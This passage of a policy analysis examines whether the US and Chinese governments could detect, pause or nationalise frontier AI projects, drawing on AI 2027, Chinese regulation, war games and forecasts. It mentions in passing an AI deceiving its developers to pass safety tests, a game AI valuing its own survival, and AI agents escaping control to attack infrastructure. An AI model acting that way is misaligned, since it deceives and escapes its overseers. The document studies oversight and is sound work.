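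The signers didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. They turned to Washington because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. A government could check that every lab was slowing down and hold them all to the same rules. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may also break antitrust law.

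Promises by individual companies have proved hard to rely on. If a model reaches the "critical" risk level, OpenAI's safety policy commits the company to pausing development until it has better controls. OpenAI wrote that threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. Several outside experts told Nolan that the models in the Hugging Face intrusion may have reached it, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether they did.

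Anthropic went further and slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

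These measures cover training and internal deployment, which the June order didn't, and they took effect without a statute or court case. But their impact may be very small. In early December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors haven't promised to wait. No outside body can enforce the schedule, so Anthropic could end the delay early if a rival pulled ahead.

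The 14-day wait may prove more useful because a law could require it of every lab. A company would lose fairly little by waiting at the late-2026 pace of AI progress, but at Agent-4's pace, OpenBrain would have had to give up about two years' worth of algorithmic progress to keep the same promise.

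## How China's party-state controls its AI developers

American labs that consider slowing down usually have a Chinese rival in mind, and in *AI 2027* the Chinese state backs that rival. China's leader, the General Secretary, has long been suspicious of software companies. By mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best lab is six months behind the American lab OpenBrain. Hawks in the party warn him that he can't ignore the race any longer, and he begins to nationalise AI research. Companies start sharing information immediately. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, where they pool algorithms, data and chips. More than 80 per cent of new chips go to a secured zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the researchers also have housing.

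The plot needs this merger because China has so few chips. In August 2027 China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent. DeepCent uses almost all of China's chips, so it has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain and progresses at about half the pace. If five Chinese companies shared those chips equally, each would have 2 per cent of the world's computing power, a tenth of OpenBrain's share. DeepCent could then hardly stay only two months behind OpenBrain, even with a stolen model, and OpenBrain's executives would lose their best argument against slowing down.

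### The merger that hasn't happened

The story's numbers have proved more accurate than its account of politics. The United Nations panel's count of the largest AI supercomputers gave China about 15 per cent of computing power, close to the story's 12 per cent, though the two figures measure different things. In May 2026 the American testing centre estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind the frontier. In November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

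There is no public sign of a merger. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October, with backing from the technology company Tencent (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). A lab that already had half the country's chips would have little need for the money. Chinese technology companies had doubled their AI spending to $139 billion, but DeepSeek's founder said "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). The number of competitors is also growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are developing their own language models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

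*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that on 6 December the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese lab, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power. MiniMax might still have been short under a national pool of computing power, but its founder was describing the limits on a separate company with its own chips.

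*AI 2027* allows a year for the merger, so Beijing could in principle still match the scenario's timeline. But it would need 40 per cent of China's AI computing power in one secured zone by February 2027, and China has mostly spread its data centres out. Under a national programme that began in 2022, it has built clusters of them in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap, according to Yu (2026) in *China's Approach to AI*.

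### Registration before release

China's most developed control over AI applies just before a product reaches the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued by seven government bodies, came into force on 15 August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to everyone at the end of August, after the first approvals. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

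The regulator can ask a provider where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. But the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A lab that kept a model for its own research would not have to register it. Chinese law therefore has much the same gap as OpenBrain's promise to Britain in *AI 2027*, which covered only external deployment.

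Once a product is on sale, the CAC can order its withdrawal without going to court, and it has been using its powers more. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the year's stricter enforcement to both labelling and new rules for particular sectors. These powers give Beijing strong control over what the public sees but very little information about models that are never released.

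### The party and the state inside companies

Chinese law gives the Communist Party another route into private companies by requiring them to support the party organisations that their employees form. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has had a party committee since 2017. The state can also buy a small stake that carries unusual rights. In April 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of the subsidiary's three directors.

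That subsidiary held licences for news and video apps, so officials probably wanted influence over content more than knowledge of AI research. A director or party secretary could still ask about an unreleased model, and an executive would find it hard to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges every organisation to assist the intelligence services. Beijing therefore has the legal authority it needs to find out about internal models. Outsiders don't know how often officials use it to ask about them, or whether a typical party secretary would understand the answers.

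### Researchers, chips and takeovers

Beijing has tightened its control over the people who build AI models. In *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg reporting, 黃 (2026) says that some leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to go abroad since earlier in 2026. In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives, even for short trips. The requirement is not a complete travel ban, and it may not cover every restricted researcher's family.

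Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans for people whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Officials need to know which researchers matter before they can restrict them, so the government presumably keeps a list. The list would help Beijing find a project's key people, but it wouldn't show what they had built.

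Chinese officials have guided companies' chip purchases more through meetings and phone calls than through published orders. In August 2025 they asked large technology companies to explain why they needed Nvidia's H20 chips. In September the CAC reportedly told several of them, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Yu describes how procurement rules, tax breaks and informal advice to state-linked data centres also guarantee some demand for Chinese chips. Beijing can learn from its talks with companies how much computing power they have and how they say they will use it. This helps officials spot a large project, but not judge the resulting model.

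The guidance can also hinder developers. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips with official encouragement, ran into repeated technical failures, and went back to Nvidia chips for training.

Beijing has shown that it can undo a foreign takeover of an AI company even after the company has moved its headquarters abroad. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was paying about $2 billion for Manus, which makes AI agents and had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. The Chinese government eventually made Meta cancel the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. By October 2026 Manus had raised $500 million on its own. A merger review gives officials access to a company's ownership and contracts, and perhaps to its technology, but only when somebody tries to buy the company.

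### How much the state pays for

The central government and other state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in January 2025. Even if they spent all of it in one year, it would equal about 6 per cent of the $139 billion that Stan reports for technology companies.

Local governments also spend money on AI, and they compete with one another. In March 2025, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu joined three separate funding rounds for Zhipu, the Beijing lab now also known as Z.ai. Later that year, several provinces reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. A state investor can see a company's accounts and may hear about its plans, but its financial interest in keeping the company going makes it a poor choice of inspector.

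### What the regulator learned from Anthropic

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese labs of secretly relaying their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers to improve their own models. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, and DeepSeek sent over 12.1 million in 14 days.

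According to reporting by The Information that Stan relays, the CAC summoned all seven companies within 12 days and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. It had not announced any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The CAC moved quickly, but it seems to have acted on a document from an American competitor, even though it licenses these companies' products and polices the data they send abroad.

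The CAC may have known earlier and acted only when the practice became public and embarrassing, which would suggest that it cared more about its labs' progress than about the data. If it didn't know, it had missed an enormous flow of traffic to a foreign company, which is much easier to detect than an AI doing research on a lab's own servers. The investigation was about Chinese users' data reaching the United States and didn't focus on Alibaba, which had sent by far the most requests.

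Officials can also ask developers about their models directly. In June and early July they met technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, "including those yet to be released", according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as participants. These talks are the best public evidence that Beijing discusses unreleased models with the labs, but they don't show that any official has tested one.

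### Who could judge a dangerous model?

The CAC and its provincial offices have tested many models, but mainly for forbidden content. The national standard behind the registration process lists 31 risks, including undermining state power, discrimination and the misuse of trade secrets. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample acceptably. A model like Agent-4, which thinks about deceiving its developers but knows what they want to hear, would easily pass.

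Researchers in China study the dangers described in fast-takeover scenarios. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of how far leading models could help with hacking and biological weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks such work, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that most of the research groups are at universities and that nobody knows how much money reaches independent researchers.

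The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country at meetings with foreign safety institutes, is a network of universities and laboratories. It cannot force a company to hand over a model. Tanner and colleagues report that at a United Nations summit in July 2026, a research academy under the industry ministry launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks internationally. China therefore has technical experts, but it is unclear whether anyone would consult them quickly if a lab reported something strange.

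No Chinese law yet clearly requires developers to test a model for loss of control before using it internally. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for serious risks. The CAC published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Mills describes this version's controls as mandatory and says it now covers agents and open-source models, although the first two versions were guidance without penalties of their own. Another state-led project is building a safety benchmark, but the risks Chen (2026) describes in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

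China may add more rules. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a general AI law. China still lacks one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes planned standards that would apply from the development stage and address the possibility of AI escaping human control. Rules like these could cover internal models, which registration doesn't. The reports give no timetable.

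### Can Beijing centralise or halt AI at will?

People who think Beijing can stop an AI developer have a good example in the payments company Ant. On 2 November 2020 Chinese regulators summoned its founder, Jack Ma. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant didn't sue, whereas Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one. Beijing could presumably stop an AI lab in a similar way. It could also cut off the lab's electricity and network connections, because state companies own the grid and the telephone networks.

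Yu instead describes "managed pluralism", in which the government sets the conditions and companies develop the technology within them. Provinces and cities compete for talent and investment. Ministries also have different aims, since the CAC is responsible for online content while the planning and industry agencies are responsible for growth. Rules can be weakened when ministries have to agree on them, as the Interim Measures were. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, three months later, only required them to take effective measures to improve the data.

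*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the competition among China's AI companies brutal. The companies' researchers are hard to replace, which is why officials want to approve their holidays. The restrictions could backfire, since Bloomberg's reporting suggests that ambitious specialists may leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission.

The record up to December 2026 suggests that Beijing is much better at stopping things than at running a single national project. One powerful agency can halt a lab by giving an order that the company is afraid to disobey. Building the collective in *AI 2027* would require Beijing to take chips from companies that paid for them, override the cities that invested in those companies, and persuade researchers who had been competing for years to share their best ideas. It might manage this in a national emergency.

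The campaign against technology companies that began with Ant wiped more than a trillion dollars off their value, and the government later tried to restore their confidence. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's founder to the same meeting of entrepreneurs. That experience might make officials hesitate to halt the country's leading AI lab on ambiguous evidence. In that respect they might resemble the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* more than the scenario's General Secretary.

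### Weights that anyone can download

Many Chinese labs also weaken Beijing's control by releasing their models' weights. The Cyberspace Administration of China can order a company to close a chatbot, but nobody can recall weights that people around the world have already copied. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The government's last real chance to restrict such a model is before its release, when the registration system may not yet have examined it.

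Beijing has not decided whether to restrict open-weight models. In a speech in July 2026, Xi called for openness and open source, and then for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading the call for openness as a final decision, because Chinese policy has long insisted on both aims. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported the same month that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who warn that the rules could change soon as models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 approach the frontier. But open models have won Chinese labs customers abroad who want cheap models they can run and adapt themselves, and a ban would give those customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

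Chinese labs that publish their methods already share some of the knowledge that the merger pools in *AI 2027*. When DeepSeek publishes a method, every other Chinese lab can use it without joining a collective or moving into a secured zone. American labs can use it too, so China gains less of an advantage than it would if its labs shared the method secretly among themselves.

### China and the United States compared

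| | China | United States | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Registers public products, tracks researchers and chip purchases, and can demand almost anything else | Relies on voluntary tests, state laws, whistleblowers and subpoenas | How much Chinese labs tell officials about internal models |
| Judging | Regulators test content, while frontier specialists work in universities and state laboratories | A small civilian centre and the security agencies test models for hacking and other dangers | Whether Chinese security agencies test unreleased models |
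| Deciding | Top leaders can overrule ministries without a new law | One official can act within hours, but new powers need Congress | How quickly a technical warning would reach China's leaders |
| Enforcing | Summonses, exit bans and withdrawals, with little risk of a lawsuit | Letters, contracts and blacklisting, which companies can challenge in court | Whether either government could stop internal research in time |

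China's advantage is clearest in enforcement and probably smallest in judgement. Its speed in deciding is harder to assess, because officials can pass orders down a hierarchy much faster than they learn of problems from below. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid. Three weeks later, the central government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. An engineer at an AI lab might similarly hesitate to report that the lab had built something it couldn't control, if the lab was the city's most famous company and the city government had invested in it.

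This also affects any agreement to slow AI down, since a government can only promise on behalf of its labs what it can check. Suppose the Chinese government had assured the US government in August 2026 that no Chinese company was training its models on Claude's answers. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the assurance would have been wrong about seven companies, though the officials who gave it might have believed it. Under *Plan A*, American inspectors in Chinese data centres could know more about some of those companies than the CAC does.

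## What war games and forecasts say about how officials would act

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet had to decide whether to halt a lab whose AI might be working against it. Two ways to guess what officials would do are to ask forecasters and to run a tabletop exercise, in which people play presidents, ministers and executives, and a facilitator tells them the results of their choices.

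Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps in a plan. If a former deputy secretary tries to shut something down and can't think of anyone able to do it, that is worth knowing even from a single game. The exercises are much weaker evidence of how often real officials would try. Players have set aside an afternoon to think about AI, while real officials have other crises, so players are likely to notice the danger sooner. They may be more willing to act on it because they lose nothing by closing an imaginary company. The people who write the rules also decide how fast AI improves and how hard it is to stop, which can largely determine the result in advance.

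### What the players know

About 25 war games informed *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a later session that was based on the finished story but was probably similar. The dozen players had roles such as president and chief of staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted half an hour and simulated a few months. Adler played the AI, which a dice roll had assigned to value its own survival above what was right for humanity.

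The person playing the president may not have known the dice results, but everyone at the table knew that AI would improve as fast as it does in *AI 2027*. The officials in that story take most of a year to grasp this. The exercise therefore tests whether people can make decisions and enforce them after the organisers have done much of the observing and judging for them.

Government players know less in *Intelligence Rising*, a game about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most of them with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and a team can take only two policy actions per turn. Companies may keep their research secret, so a government has to rely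 on what they reveal or on its spies.

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says the think tank has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. In each two-hour session, players usually act as the Cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

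RAND ran a second scenario, "Two Moonshots", six times. It resembles OpenBrain's briefings to the White House more closely than the first does. In this scenario, described in another *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), American intelligence first tells the players that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The players have to decide whether to believe either claim.

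### How often they stopped or took over a project

*AI 2027* doesn't report how many of its exercises ended with the government halting or nationalising the project, so readers can't check whether the Oversight Committee's 6–4 vote resembles what players usually did.

RAND's reports don't include such a count either. Smith and colleagues list what players wanted to know and wished they could do, and Predd and colleagues summarise players' arguments. The omission follows from RAND's purpose, which Rich Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". "Robot Insurgency" also starts too late to test whether officials would halt a project, because the AI has already escaped.

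*Intelligence Rising* provides the most evidence, although it comes mainly from the facilitators' recollections. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They recall that complete nationalisation was less common in the United States than in China, and that American attempts typically came late in the game. The American government more often formed a partnership with a company, which often kept the final say over whether to deploy the most advanced AI. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act.

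The facilitators' most striking finding was that no company team about to deploy the most advanced AI ever chose to delay because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the chance in almost every game. If all 43 games had reached that point and were independent of one another, the result would suggest that teams would accept a delay less than about 7 per cent of the time. But that would be the rate among people playing this game, which has formal conditions for victory and ends soon after the choice. The only consequence for players who choose wrongly is hearing a description of a bad outcome.

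The players were also unusually well informed about AI. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI catastrophe. Such players would probably be more cautious than real executives, so their refusal to wait is some evidence that competition can overcome sincere concern about safety. However, the rules of the game may have created much of the pressure.

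Agreements between governments did little better. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. This suggests that a last-minute treaty without inspectors would be fragile. It doesn't show that an agreement like *Plan A* would fail, because the facilitators made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification.

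### What held the players back

Some of the obstacles came from the game's rules. When the American team in *Intelligence Rising* tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could make the team pass an extra test representing opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The difference between American and Chinese nationalisation is therefore partly an assumption of the game. The slowness of governments is also partly an assumption, because the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless a government acted early.

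The players' choices within those rules are more informative. With only two actions per turn, players couldn't address everything, but they chose what to neglect. Even when companies were trying to build the most advanced AI, some government players still used their actions on misinformation, data governance or autonomous weapons. They also tended to lose interest in safety after taking one strong measure, and American teams spent turns trying to win elections.

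In "Two Moonshots", players who worried most about China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those who worried most about AI itself would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many players responded to the company's announcement by wanting to help it, and recommended investment and looser energy regulation.

Players in "Robot Insurgency" were willing to shut down a great deal, but all four groups questioned whether the government could switch off vehicles, robots and infrastructure on a large scale. The players lacked a list of the systems most at risk and a way to coordinate with the companies that ran them. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, and noted that most of them work in the private sector.

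The players couldn't settle on a response until they knew who was behind the attack. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if China had launched it, but if an AI had, they needed Chinese help to lock down networks, which would be hard to get during a mobilisation. The scenario revealed the attacker after a week. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacker was identified only once OpenAI recognised its own models.

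Embarrassment can also hold officials back. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which criminals exploited a model whose developer the government had publicly funded. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

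### The odds of a government project

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop to forecast whether the US government would build advanced AI itself. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the results. The 11 participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, whose backgrounds included the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of AI companies. They gave estimates individually, compared their reasons, looked at historical cases and then revised their numbers.

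The milestone, which the workshop called AIR-10, was an AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test for it by checking whether a team achieves as much in one week with the AI as in ten weeks without any AI made after 2022. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquired the finished version to deploy as it saw fit.

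| Average estimate | What it refers to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | A government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 | The first AIR-10 is developed in the US by the end of 2035 |
| 14% | The government coordinates two or more labs to build it | Same |
| 9% | One company builds it under a voluntary contract | Same |
| 4% | A government lab builds it from start to finish | Same |
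| 4% | The government takes over one company's project partway through and finishes it | Same |
| 3% | The government legally compels one company to build it | Same |
| 46% | The Pentagon or an intelligence agency has primary control of the project | A government-led project builds and acquires the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035 |

The 34 per cent is the average of the participants' central estimates. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and these ranges averaged 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent.

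The 46 per cent applies only if there is a government-led project, so the chance of a military or intelligence project under the original condition is about 0.34 × 0.46, or 16 per cent. The 3 per cent refers to forcing a company to build the system, so it doesn't measure how likely the government is to force one to stop. The 4 per cent for nationalisation covers only a takeover during the final project. An earlier takeover would count as a government lab, and a takeover after the model was finished wouldn't count as a government-led project.

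The 66 per cent chance of a private project could therefore still leave the government with a great deal of control, including the power to halt the project. In one of the workshop's examples, the White House receives daily reports on a training run and can order it to stop. This would still count as private development if the company kept the finished model. *AI 2027* also counts as private, because OpenBrain's research is already ten times faster in June 2027, four months before the Oversight Committee exists.

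Participants who doubted that the government would take the lead mostly thought it would prefer to support private companies, or that AIR-10 would arrive before the government had a plan. One wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention." Five said that legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. Another participant argued that a sudden disaster was unlikely to surprise officials because they would know about progress inside the companies. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence against this, because only OpenAI could see the first warning signs.

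The historical cases pointed to a larger role for government. In a set of 35 American innovations, the government led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of past AI developments. A simple model that weighted all five categories of innovation equally gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a range of 21 to 88 per cent. Eight participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but most changes were small.

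In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put a lower chance, 13 per cent, on a government project developing "transformative AI". The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Metaculus used a different milestone and didn't ask specifically about the United States. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, declined to give probabilities. They expected national-security worries to lead the US government to take control step by step, and considered a new Manhattan Project unrealistic.

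### Shared assumptions and the record of 2026

These sources are less independent than they may appear. *AI 2027* drew on its team's exercises, and the team then built a new exercise around the story. The three facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote up the lessons. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented on the forecasting workshop's work. The funders of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long concerned about AI catastrophe, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. If all these people are wrong about how fast AI will improve, their exercises will tend to share the error.

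Officials were better represented in some games than in others. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs of "Robot Insurgency", including 11 in the final run. Analysts filled most of the other places. They may know more about AI than a typical Cabinet secretary but have less experience of being blamed for a decision.

Nobody can score the forecasts yet, because no lab has publicly reached AIR-10. The war games are even harder to score, because most don't produce testable predictions. Organisers could fix this by asking players before the game what they expect real officials to do within a year, and publishing the answers.

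The events of 2026 partly fit the games. The government mostly reacted to models that companies had already built. It tightened its control in steps, much as Cheng and Katzke had expected, without nationalising a lab. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but apparently dropped the idea. But the export order in June took effect within hours and needed no committee like the ones RAND simulates, so officials can act faster than the exercises suggest when one person has the authority and the target is a product on sale. Anthropic also slowed down voluntarily in November, which no final-turn team in *Intelligence Rising* did, although the company was giving up much less than those teams would have.
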